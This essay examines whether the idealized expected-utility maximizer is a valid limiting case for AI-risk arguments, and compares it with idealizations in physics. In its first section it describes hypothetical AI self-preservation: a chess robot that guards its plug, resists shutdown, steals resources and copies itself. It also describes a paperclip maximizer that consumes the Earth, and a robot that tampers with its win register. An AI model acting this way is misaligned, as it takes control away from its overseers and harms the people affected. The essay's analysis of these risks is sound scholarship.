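# Idealized maximizers as a limiting case in arguments about AI risk

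## The perfect maximizer and the claim that it is a limiting case

An idealized maximizer is an imagined agent with unlimited computing power that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Economists use much the same idea as a standard of rational choice. In the 2000s, writers who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe began to use it to predict how a machine far more capable than any person would behave, and most of their predictions were grim. No such agent can exist, and much of the argument since then has been over whether conclusions about it apply to machines that people can build.

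### Expected utility

Expected utility combines a measure of what an agent wants with a measure of what it believes. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an action can usually lead to more than one outcome, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that could follow from action a. P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

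Suppose a chess-playing robot has a utility function equal to the total number of games it ever wins. Tonight there is a 20 percent chance that a technician will switch it off for good. If the robot spends the evening playing, it wins 5 games and has an 80 percent chance of surviving to win another 100, so the expected utility of playing is 5 + 0.8 × 100 = 85. If it spends the evening guarding its plug, it wins nothing tonight but is sure to survive and win the 100 later games, so a maximizer guards the plug. If the risk of a switch-off were only 2 percent, playing would be worth 5 + 0.98 × 100 = 103, and the robot would play. Survival has value for the robot only because it allows more wins, so the robot guards the plug only when the future wins it would expect to lose by playing outnumber the games it would win tonight.

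The robot example comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009); the figures are only for illustration. Omohundro expects capable machines to choose in this way because of a theorem from economics. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs obey the axioms of expected utility theory and probability. One axiom, for instance, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. According to the theorem, a coherent agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expected utility of some utility function. Omohundro argues that an agent that breaks the axioms can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Circular preferences, for example, can lead it to give up resources as it trades its way back to what it started with.

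### Paperclips and instrumental convergence

The best-known idealized maximizer makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would not change this goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has, and a machine without that goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom limited this step to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and remarked that humans may not have one. A modest goal does not necessarily prevent an agent from acquiring more and more resources. In a footnote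 to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count, and keep acquiring resources for the checks, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

The paperclip story would also work with many other goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and held that they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argued that the chess robot would break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to unplug it. Bostrom stated more carefully that some means raise the chance of success for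 a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. However, an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy way to gather and use them, or if it has rivals of similar power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the case for power as a convergent goal and concluded that there is some truth in it, though it may not help much in predicting what agents will do.

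### The complaint and the reply

Critics object that no real system is a perfect maximizer. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that utility maximization is computationally intractable, because finding the best of all available actions takes more computation than any physical machine can perform. Every goal-directed thing in the physical world is therefore at best what Grace calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes toward some goal without taking every effective opportunity to reach it. A thermostat is a simple example. A more capable thermostat might also open and close the windows, and many improvements later it might keep the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Humans fall somewhere in this range. Grace saw no clear economic reason for AI systems to move to the far end of it, since a machine that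 maximizes a slightly wrong goal would serve its owner badly.

The language models of the mid-2020s gave the complaint some empirical support. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein observed that these models had become excellent reasoners without seeming to be maximizers of any kind, contrary to what the older arguments would suggest. They attributed this to training on human text. They also warned that reasoning models, which are trained further with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, might move back toward the alien style of a game-playing program.

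Defenders can grant that no perfect maximizer will ever exist and still argue that AI systems approach one as optimization pressure grows. Optimization pressure is the strength of any process, such as training, selection, competition or self-modification, that favours systems which score higher on some measure. In this limiting-case defense, the perfect agent plays somewhat the same role as the frictionless plane in a physics course.

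Omohundro's talk contains an early version of the claim. In markets and natural selection, irrational behaviour is a disadvantage only where some competitor is already exploiting it. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself would look for every weakness it could have, and would have an incentive to remove them all. Omohundro said the limit of that process is to behave as a rational economic agent, but that the incentive holds only if the repairs don't take too many resources. A machine that weighs the resources needed for each repair will stop when the next one would use more than it saves. It is then a bounded agent (one with finite computing power, memory and time) making good use of its means, and it may or may not resemble the perfect maximizer.

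In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) accepts another argument for modeling very capable agents as maximizers of expected utility. The argument is that if people could spot a failure of coherence in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too, and would fix it if the fix were worth the trouble. A very capable agent should therefore look coherent to people. Shah denies that danger follows, because a coherent agent need not have anything one would ordinarily call a goal.

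Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named the outlook behind such arguments "realism about rationality" in September 2018. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* quotes a description of it as a mindset "in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness." Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but they have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. One animal can be fitter than another without there being any such thing as a perfectly fit animal. If intelligence works the same way, there may be no such thing as perfect rationality for clever machines to approach.

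Many readers disliked the framing, and according to the wiki page, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. A defender can also accept the comparison without being troubled by it, since biologists do very well with a concept they cannot reduce to a formula. Ngo later summarized the dispute more plainly as being over how much people can learn from "the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence" about the AGIs they worry about. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) On that version, both sides can agree that the perfect maximizer is an idealization and argue about what can be inferred from it.

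### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the limiting-case defense has four premises.

- Danger premise: an idealized maximizer with almost any goal would act against human interests.
- Convergence premise: more optimization pressure moves AI systems toward the idealized maximizer in the respects that matter.
- Continuity premise: systems near the ideal share its dangerous behaviour.
- Proximity premise: AI development will bring systems near enough to the ideal for the continuity premise to apply.

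The conclusion is that AI development, unless someone changes its course, will produce systems that act against human interests.

The paperclip example and instrumental convergence support only the premise that a perfect maximizer would be dangerous. Without that premise, AI systems might be approaching an ideal that nobody needs to fear. Even supporters of the premise have to allow for exceptions. Grace notes that a utility function that is easy to satisfy, or that concerns only the near future, need not give an agent an interest in controlling everything.

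The convergence premise connects the ideal with the course of AI development. If it fails, the paperclip maximizer is one conceivable machine among many, and its behaviour is no guide to what engineers will build. The arguments from exploitation give the premise only limited support. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that they show some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent but do not prove that it must be. Bostrom went further in the paper that named instrumental convergence, arguing that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookie, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone. Engineers could also aim at the ideal deliberately. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, discusses which decision theory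 designers of autonomous agents should follow and what expected utility theory offers them.

The assumption of continuity, that a nearly perfect maximizer would do nearly what a perfect one does, is easy to overlook because it seems natural. Suppose a chess robot picks the best available action in 999 decisions out of 1,000, the exception being that it never interferes with its plug. It is very close to the ideal by a count of decisions, but nothing like it in the one respect that worried people, which is whether it would interfere with its plug. A defender of the limiting-case claim has to say what "near" means and show that systems near the ideal in that sense are dangerous.

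Even if all of this is right, real systems might move toward the ideal but stop far short of it, or take a thousand years to reach it, so the argument needs the proximity premise. Grace describes the difficulty as pressures of unknown but finite strength having to lift AI systems over a bar of unknown height. How fast a given system becomes more coherent and how goal-directed it would have to be to cause a disaster are both empirical questions.

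Both premises can also be true without the conclusion following, if the convergence premise holds for one kind of nearness to the perfect maximizer (fewer exploitable preferences, say) and the continuity premise holds only for another. Grace, for example, doubts that the "goal-directedness" that customers pay for, or that training produces, is the same property that makes an agent want to control the universe.

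The argument can matter even if none of its four premises is certain. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, gets about 0.41 for all four together, which is high for a catastrophe. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails. Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems with fairly human motives could be a catastrophic risk simply because they would compete with people for scarce resources, as people do with one another.

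### Three different limits

People who speak of "the limit" may mean unlimited computing power, ever stronger selection for success, or ever harder optimization of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what someone wants). These can be very different, as a chess machine shows.

If a chess program gets more computing power and nothing else changes, it looks further ahead. With enough power, it could examine every possible continuation and play perfectly, but it would still only move pieces. Its model of the world includes the board but no plug or technician, so it would never make the calculation that led the robot to guard its plug.

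If computing power is held fixed, selection could start with a thousand programs, each allowed one second per move. In each round, the half that win least are discarded and the rest are copied with small random changes. After many rounds, the survivors will be very good at beating one another at that speed. They need not play perfectly, and they need not calculate expected utilities, because memorised openings and traps may do better in the time. Grace imagines a similar household machine, made of a huge collection of reflexes (such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north"). It reliably tidies the house, never looks for new ways of tidying it, and is under no pressure to become more coherent.

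The proxy case comes from Omohundro. The chess robot has an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is about winning games, a more capable robot wins more of them. If the function is about making the number in the register as large as possible, the robot raises the number by winning games until it is capable enough to alter the register, and then it raises the number directly and gives up chess.

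Actual development mixes these processes. Salib and Goldstein describe the training of reasoning models as using a good deal of computation to favour whatever produces answers that a checker marks as correct, and a checker's mark is a proxy. But the premises rely on different limits. The idealized maximizer has unlimited computing power by definition, while the case for the convergence premise rests largely on selection and self-repair, and the harm in the paperclip story comes from a goal that differs from the one its designers meant to install. A defender who draws on all three needs some reason to think they lead to the same agent. Sometimes they lead to different ones. For example, when every program in a game has one second per move, selection can favour the one that calculates less.

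## Why the frictionless plane works in physics

The frictionless plane is an imaginary slope so smooth that it doesn't slow an object sliding down it. Physicists use it to predict how objects will move on real slopes, and they can work out how far off those predictions will be. Anyone who defends the perfect maximizer by this comparison needs a similar way to work out how far real machines will depart from predictions based on it.

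### A block on a slope

Gravity pulls a block down a slope, and friction resists with a force proportional to how hard the block presses on the surface. Together they give a sliding block the acceleration

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

Here g is 9.81 metres per second squared (m/s²), θ is the angle of the slope, and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding. On a frictionless plane μ is zero, so at 30 degrees the block accelerates at 4.905 m/s². On a very slippery real slope with μ = 0.01, it accelerates at 4.820 m/s², about 1.7 percent less. In a worked example from Northwestern Polytechnic, the surface is rougher, with μ = 0.25, and the block accelerates at 2.78 m/s², 43 percent less than on the frictionless plane.

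In general, friction reduces the frictionless acceleration by a fraction μ / tan θ. Halving the coefficient therefore halves the error. But the error also grows as the slope gets shallower, so a small coefficient does not guarantee a small error. At 1 degree, the same μ of 0.01 reduces the acceleration by 57 percent.

A block at rest behaves differently, because friction holds it in place until the pull of gravity along the slope exceeds a maximum set by the coefficient of static friction. As the University of Central Florida's *Chapter 5 Further Applications of Newton's Laws* notes, this coefficient is larger than the one for a moving block. If the static coefficient is greater than tan θ, which is 0.577 at 30 degrees, the block never moves. The frictionless calculation has the block travelling at nearly 5 metres per second after one second, so it is wrong about whether the block moves at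 all, and a small correction cannot fix that.

Physicists can trust the frictionless plane in suitable cases because they know it leaves out friction, can calculate friction's effect, and can reduce that effect in an experiment by polishing or oiling the surfaces. XYZ Homework's *6.2 Friction* describes the behaviour of friction as still not completely understood, and textbooks give its coefficients to only one or two digits, but a rough value is often enough. If the coefficient μ is between 0.005 and 0.015, friction reduces the acceleration of a block sliding down a 30-degree slope by between 0.9 and 2.6 percent.

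Whether an error is small enough depends on what the model is for. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give the example of a stick figure, which is accurate enough for studying how arms and legs swing when people walk but useless for studying facial expressions.

### Galilean, minimal and multiple models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists both frictionless planes and fully rational agents as examples of idealized models. But the two may support different conclusions, because scientists idealize for different reasons. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) distinguishes Galilean idealization, minimal models, and the use of several models at once.

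Galilean idealization means leaving out a known complication to make a problem tractable, intending to put it back later. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described it in 1985 and named it after Galileo, who worked out the path of a projectile by combining steady horizontal motion with a steadily accelerating fall. The University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles* reproduces the analysis, along with objections to it and Galileo's replies. One of McMullin's examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored the effects of relativity on the electron. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added them, and the improved theory accounted for fine details in the light that hydrogen gives off. It reduced to Bohr's version for electrons moving much more slowly than light. This kind of idealization lets physicists make approximate predictions about real systems in which the missing factor is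 small, and estimate the error.

Minimal models contain only the few factors that their makers think produce a pattern, and nobody plans to add the rest. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market is much like this. It attributes the price difference between new and used cars entirely to sellers knowing more than buyers about the cars they sell. An economist may conclude from the model that unequal knowledge can produce a price gap, but not how large the gap will be for a particular car.

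Scientists may also keep several contradictory models of the same thing. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes, and for others as a set of particles moving almost independently in shells. A model's success on some questions justifies using it for those questions, but gives little reason to trust it on others. The borders of these categories are open to dispute. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that Weisberg's account of multiple models misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run a collection of models together.

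The limiting-case defense works only if the perfect maximizer is a Galilean idealization, because its conclusions are about how real machines will behave as they get closer to the ideal. As a minimal model, the perfect maximizer could show why goals as different as winning chess games and making paperclips can both give a reason to acquire resources, but not how strongly that reason would affect any particular machine's behavior. If it is one model among several, its users need a reason to prefer it for questions about catastrophe over alternatives such as a model of AI systems as imitators of human writers.

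People can also mean different things by the same assumption. Mäki, in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, sorts idealizations by whether they concern negligibility, applicability, tractability or an early step in building a model, and includes the perfectly rational "economic man" among the examples. "Assume there is no friction" can mean that friction is too weak to matter here, that the theory applies only where friction is weak, that the math is easier without it, or that friction will be added at the next stage. Only the first is a claim about the actual slope. Similarly, someone who assumes a perfect maximizer to simplify the math has not yet made a claim about AI systems.

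### Laymon's test

If an idealized theory is strictly false, it is not obvious how evidence could support it. Ronald Laymon, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1980 that such a theory gains support when more realistic assumptions bring better predictions. Liu, in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, puts the test in symbols. Take a series of versions of the theory, each less idealized than the one before, and let P with a subscript stand for the prediction of each version and P_E for the experimental result. The theory passes if

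|P_j − P_E| < |P_i − P_E|

whenever version j is less idealized than version i. Suppose a careful measurement on the 30-degree slope gives 4.81 m/s². The frictionless prediction misses by 0.095. With μ = 0.01 in the equation, the miss shrinks to 0.010, and a term for air resistance might shrink it further. If adding friction had moved the prediction away from the measurement, physicists would have to look for some other source of error, possibly in the theory itself.

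Experimenters can also reduce friction to bring real conditions closer to the theory. A block that leaves the slope at 2 metres per second and slides onto a level surface will stop after about 20 metres if μ is 0.01, and after about 200 metres if μ is 0.001. The less friction there is, the closer the block comes to moving at constant speed forever, as an undisturbed object would under the law of inertia.

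Liu thinks the right approach depends on whether the ideal object is physically possible. A frictionless block could exist, though none does, so experimenters should try to approach that condition. An ideal gas consists of molecules with no size, which could not exist, so the assumption should be relaxed to see whether the predictions improve. An agent with unlimited computing power seems to belong with the sizeless molecules, except in a world as small as noughts and crosses, where an ordinary computer can examine every possible game and play perfectly. Defenders who speak of AI systems approaching the ideal are treating it more like the frictionless block, and they need to explain why they can do so for a world as complicated as the real one.

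Philosophers have long disputed whether idealized laws describe anything real. Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that such laws are true only in physicists' models, which nothing in the world matches. Laymon replied that the laws can be true even though the models are false. Liu agrees with Laymon about frictionless motion, but compares Boyle's law, which comes from the ideal gas, to a map that guides people toward a better theory. The theorem that a coherent agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility holds on any of these views. The open question is whether it also describes a tendency in agents that are not coherent, as the law of inertia describes something about blocks that do slow down.

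Passing Laymon's test is also fairly weak evidence for a theory. Laymon raised the case of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Increasingly realistic phlogiston theories might have made increasingly accurate predictions, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Wheeler, in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, considers Laymon's whole approach to confirmation deeply flawed. In a paper on engineering, Laymon (1989) pointed out that a theory can fit an experiment because errors in its assumptions happen to cancel, and that an engineer needs to know whether a good fit will carry over to new cases. This worry is especially serious for arguments about AI risk, where the systems that matter most are more capable than any researchers have tested.

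Laymon later stated a condition for applying conclusions about an ideal system to real ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the closer a system's properties come to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal system's behaviour. Applied to machines, this is very nearly the continuity premise. The condition can fail because a property may approach one value as systems get closer to the ideal but have a different value in the ideal system itself.

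### Putting the complications back

Adding friction to the slope takes one extra term. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue that putting complications back is usually much harder, and that philosophers have too often assumed scientists can simply reverse their idealizations. Many scientists instead started with a simple model and built on it, and never had a full description of the world to return to. Making such a model more realistic can mean reassembling its parts, rewriting its mathematics, giving concrete meaning to its abstract terms, or fitting it to a particular situation. All of this is creative work and may produce a rather different model.

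Sometimes a model's false assumptions depend so much on one another that a modeler cannot remove them one at a time. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, calls these holistic distortions. The idealized maximizer may contain some. If a modeler drops the assumption of unlimited computing power, the agent can no longer compare every possible action, so the modeler has to add a way of deciding which actions it considers. The agent also cannot check all of its beliefs against one another, so they may not be coherent. Correcting one assumption therefore leaves the modeler with a new theory of how the agent chooses.

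Luo and Chua accept that nobody ever recovers a full description of a real system, but they consider that too much to ask. A model earns some trust if scientists can show that it comes close to a more realistic one, even when the more realistic one is also idealized. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n units of gas, with R a constant. It ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation puts both back:

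(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

In the van der Waals equation, the constant b accounts for the volume of the molecules and a for the attraction between them. Both corrections are small at low pressure and high temperature, so chemists know where they can rely on the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

When scientists can't correct an idealized model by adding a term, they can sometimes reach much the same conclusion by a different method, from weaker assumptions. This happened with black holes. The earliest models assumed perfect symmetry and implied a singularity, a place where general relativity breaks down. For a long time many physicists suspected that the singularities came from the symmetry and would not form when real, lopsided stars collapsed. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved theorems that predict singularities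 without assuming symmetry. Deriving dangerous resource-seeking from models of agents that do not maximize anything would strengthen the argument about AI in a similar way.

In a 2023 book on epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, Daniel Greco argues that every model is idealized and that pointing this out is no objection to any of them. In *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of the book, Thorstad agrees and concludes that a critic should name the factor a model leaves out and show that it matters. Greco also warns that a more realistic assumption can make a model worse. Game theorists often assume common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Stopping the series after a few steps looks more realistic, but by at least one standard measure it makes the agent's state of mind more complex.

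Greco holds that although modeling people as having coherent degrees of belief involves idealization, it doesn't follow that their actual beliefs are incoherent. Thorstad thinks this claim goes too far, since it can look like a denial of some of the most significant discoveries about human thinking. The disagreement matters for the convergence premise because if coherence belonged only to the models that people choose to apply, there would be no fact about whether a machine was becoming more coherent.

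### Ideal thinkers as a measuring instrument

Psychologists have used models of perfect thinkers for decades, although people do not think perfectly. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that these models are valuable mainly for showing where human behaviour departs from them. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation in the same way when they calculated the path of Uranus, found that the planet strayed from it, and in 1846 discovered the planet responsible, Neptune. To detect the discrepancy, they needed an exact prediction and had to account for an interaction between Jupiter and Saturn that had been hiding it.

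Fleig-Goldstein's main example from psychology is categorization. Suppose someone meets a series of insects, some of which sting, and wants to know which new ones to avoid. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson described an ideal method, which considers every possible grouping of the insects seen so far and updates the probability of each grouping after every encounter. This quickly becomes impractical, because even ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

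Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared people with programs that approximate the ideal by keeping only a limited number of groupings, chosen at random according to their probabilities. A program that kept 100 groupings came fairly close to the ideal answer, but the one that best matched human performance kept only one. It also departed from the ideal in two ways that people do. People's answers depend on the order in which they see the examples, and when one grouping has a 90 percent chance of being right under the ideal and another has 10 percent, about a tenth of people choose the unlikely one. People who choose this way are right 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while always picking the likelier grouping would make them right 90 percent of the time.

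Thomas Icard then asked why a mind would keep only one grouping, since programs that kept ten did better in simulations. Going from one to two improved the results so little that it would be worthwhile only if the burden of the extra time and energy were less than 1 or 2 percent of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong prediction. The gap between people and the ideal thus becomes an estimate of how burdensome thinking is. Fleig-Goldstein adds that researchers still have to build this estimate into their theories and check that it improves predictions about other tasks. Otherwise the burden could be invented to save the assumption that people make the best use of what they have.

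This success supports the convergence premise less than it might seem to. The method works even if people never get closer to the perfect thinker, because it uses the ideal to find out what limits them. Fleig-Goldstein also allows that the best method for a mind with limited resources may be a different computation rather than an approximation of the ideal one, and this may be true of machines too.

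Near-ideal behaviour also leaves open what produces it. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* discusses a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles after noticing a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which is similar to the Xi'an noodles but not as good. A perfectly rational agent would not let an option it would never choose reverse its preference between the other two. On one account, the diner has fixed, coherent preferences but only unreliable access to them, and the third dish provides a hint about what they are. On another, the preferences are only tendencies to choose in certain ways, with no coherent ranking underneath. Aronowitz gives the two accounts identical mathematics, so they predict the same choices. Similarly, if an AI system acted almost like a maximizer, its behaviour alone might not settle whether it had a stable goal that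 it pursued imperfectly.

### What an idealized agent would have to satisfy

The perfect maximizer would deserve the kind of trust that physicists place in the frictionless plane if researchers could give good answers to these questions:

- What does the ideal leave out? Limits on computing power, memory and time are known omissions. Vague or conflicting goals may be another, and there could be some that nobody has listed.
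- How much difference does each omission make? For the slope, the answer is μ / tan θ. A defender would need some way to estimate the error for a machine with particular limits.
- Can experimenters make the omitted factors smaller and watch what happens? The behaviour to watch is the kind that people fear, such as interfering with an off switch, and not only the machine's score on a test.
- Is there a threshold, like the static friction that holds a block in place, that would keep a machine from ever starting to behave like the ideal?
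- Do predictions about real AI systems improve when modelers put the limits back in, and do those predictions hold up for more capable systems than the ones on which researchers tested them?

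## When a limit misleads about what approaches it

The continuity premise is that a nearly perfect maximizer would do nearly what a perfect one does. Mathematicians face a more general version of this assumption whenever they take a limit, which is that the members of a series come to share the limit's properties as they approach it. They often do, and physicists depend on this. But in some very simple series, the members never come to share a particular property of the limit, however close they get to it in other ways.

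### Stretched shapes

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, illustrates this by tracking the ratio of surface area to volume as three shapes grow, each starting as a sphere of radius 1. The first lengthens into a capsule, a cylinder with a rounded cap at each end. The second stretches into an ellipsoid, which is widest in the middle and tapers to its tips. The third stays a sphere and gets bigger.

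The ratio for a capsule whose cylinder has length a is (2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3), which tends to 2 as a grows. The ellipsoid's ratio tends to 3π/4. The ratio for a sphere of radius r is 3/r, which tends to zero as r grows. In the table, size means the length of the capsule's cylinder, the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its tip, or the sphere's radius.

| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Value the ratio tends to | Ratio of the infinite shape |
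|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.118 | 2.013 | 2 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Ellipsoid | 2.367 | 2.356 | 2.356 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Sphere | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | no such shape |

Norton calls the value that the ratio tends to a limit property, and the infinite shape a limit system. For the capsule, the limit property equals the infinite cylinder's ratio, so anyone who wants the ratio for a very long capsule can use the cylinder's instead. The ellipsoid approaches the same cylinder, but its ratio stays near 2.36 because it tapers. At any fixed distance from the middle, the radius approaches 1 as the ellipsoid grows, so the middle looks more and more like a cylinder. Halfway to the tip, however, the radius is always 0.87. The narrowing affects the same share of the shape at every length, and disappears only in the infinite cylinder, which has no tip.

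As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches zero. This is a limit property without a limit system, because there is no infinite sphere that could have a ratio of zero. A sphere is a set of points equally far from a centre, and no point is infinitely far from another.

These cases are the reason Norton separates approximation from idealization, two words that many philosophers use interchangeably. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself. An idealization, in this narrower sense, is a different thing, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. When a body falls from rest through thin air, its speed after time t is

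v = gt − gkt²/2 + ...

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small number for the resistance of the air. Keeping only the term gt gives an approximation. Saying that the body behaves like one falling in a vacuum gives the same number, but it brings in a second body, which has properties of its own. *The spacetime/matter-dichotomy in the early universe* (2026) warns that people easily mistake exact features of the second system for exact features of the first, and finds that mistake in a current argument about theories of gravity.

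The claim that a perfect maximizer would turn the Earth into paperclip factories describes a limit system. The continuity premise depends on a limit property, which is what happens to the behaviour of actual machines as they improve. A defender has to show that the two match, as they do for capsules, when they could easily differ, as they do for ellipsoids. Suppose that each time a machine improves, it can attempt harder problems, and that it always handles a fixed share of its problems, the hardest ones, far from perfectly. A tester who kept giving it the same problems would see it approach perfection, while its behaviour over everything it attempted stayed a constant distance from perfection.

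A limit system can also have properties that appear nowhere in the series leading to it. If a finite row of weights joined by springs is at rest, it stays at rest until something disturbs it. Norton shows that the same equations allow an infinite row to start moving with no cause. In the infinite row, each weight gets its push from the next one along. This can't happen in a finite row because the last weight has nothing beyond it to push it. Physicists who study infinite systems rule out this kind of motion by adding conditions, such as a cap on how far each weight can move, so that the infinite system matches the finite ones.

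Norton concludes that the infinite system is at best dispensable in this kind of reasoning. We can know that the system is trustworthy only if we already know the limit property, which is all the approximation needs. A defender of the perfect maximizer might answer that people study it because limited agents are too hard to analyse. That is a good reason to study it, but it does not make the maximizer's behaviour a reliable guide to how limited agents behave.

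### Half a maggot

A limit is singular when what is true at the limit differs in kind from what is true arbitrarily close to it. *Singular Limits* (Berry 2002) gives the example of biting into an apple and finding part of a maggot. Someone who finds half a maggot may have eaten the other half, and someone who finds a third may have eaten two-thirds. As the fraction found shrinks toward zero, the amount that may have been eaten approaches one whole maggot. But someone who finds no maggot has probably eaten none.

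According to Berry, limits in physics are usually singular, even in a case as ordinary as two flashlights shining on the same wall. Because light is a wave, the brightness at a point on the wall is 2 + 2 cos 2φ, in units where one flashlight gives a brightness of 1, and φ depends on how the two waves line up there. The brightness varies between 0 and 4 across the wall in a pattern of fringes. Light of shorter wavelength makes the fringes finer but no fainter, so the brightness at a point never settles at 2. The average brightness over any patch large enough for an eye or a camera to register does approach 2, which is the doubling that everyday experience suggests.

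The simple theory therefore predicts the average correctly, but not the values at individual points. Similarly, a machine's average score might approach the ideal while its individual decisions still vary widely. That would be good enough for many purposes, but not when a single bad decision could be disastrous.

### The dispute over boiling

Philosophers of physics have argued for decades over a singular limit that seems to describe the real world better than finite systems do. Boiling is a phase transition, a sudden change in the state of a substance. Thermodynamics, which describes heat without mentioning molecules, represents this change as a jump or a kink in a graph. In statistical mechanics, physicists try to explain the same graph from the behaviour of the particles by adding up one smooth term for every arrangement they could be in. For a magnet made of N tiny magnets, each pointing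 up or down, there are 2^N terms. A finite sum of such terms is always smooth, so a graph with a kink requires infinitely many particles, even though the water in a kettle boils with a finite number of molecules.

*Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman 2004) argues that the kink represents something real and that physicists cannot do without the infinite limit. Pointing out that a large finite system comes close does not answer the argument, because its curve is still smooth, however sharp it looks. Batterman accepts that in most conditions assuming infinitely many particles is harmless, much like assuming no friction, because theorists can correct for it. The exceptions are critical points, where the difference between two phases vanishes.

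The other main example is water dripping from a tap. The equations that treat water as a continuous fluid break down when a drop separates, producing infinite values. They also explain why the neck of water has the same shape at that moment however the drop was formed, which a record of every molecule's movements would not make clear. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), Batterman calls such idealizations "explanatorily ineliminable."

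Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that the behaviour already appears, in a weaker form, before the limit, and that this weaker form is the physically real one. A simple function makes the point:

g_N(x) = −1 if x is below −1/N, Nx if x is between −1/N and 1/N, and +1 if x is above 1/N

The graph is a ramp that gets steeper as N grows. For every finite N it is unbroken, and in the limit it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. At x = 0.01, its height is 0.01 when N is 1, 0.1 when N is 10, and 1 from N = 100 onwards, exactly as in the limit. The jump looks mysterious if one considers only whether the graph is broken and ignores these heights. A magnet behaves much like this, with x as the strength of an outside magnetic field and g_N as the magnetization of N atoms. With enough atoms, the change is so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump.

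Most philosophers who have written on the question since seem to side with Butterfield. Norton adds that establishing a true discontinuity in a kettle would refute the atomic theory of matter. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming large, becoming infinite*, treat phase transitions as "incipient singularities" in large but finite systems. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) lists five works against Batterman, including Butterfield's, and agrees with them because real systems never have the exact properties of infinite ones.

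Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, takes up a harder case. Some real materials settle into a state that points in one direction, although the laws governing them favour no direction. Quantum theory seems at first to allow this only in an infinite system, with no finite system even approximating it. Landsman's solution is that sensitivity to small asymmetric disturbances grows exponentially with a system's size, so in a very large finite system the slightest disturbance is enough to select a direction. The infinite model therefore described the behaviour correctly, unlike the finite model that left out the disturbances. This should encourage anyone who reasons from perfect agents, although in physics people could observe the behaviour before they could explain it.

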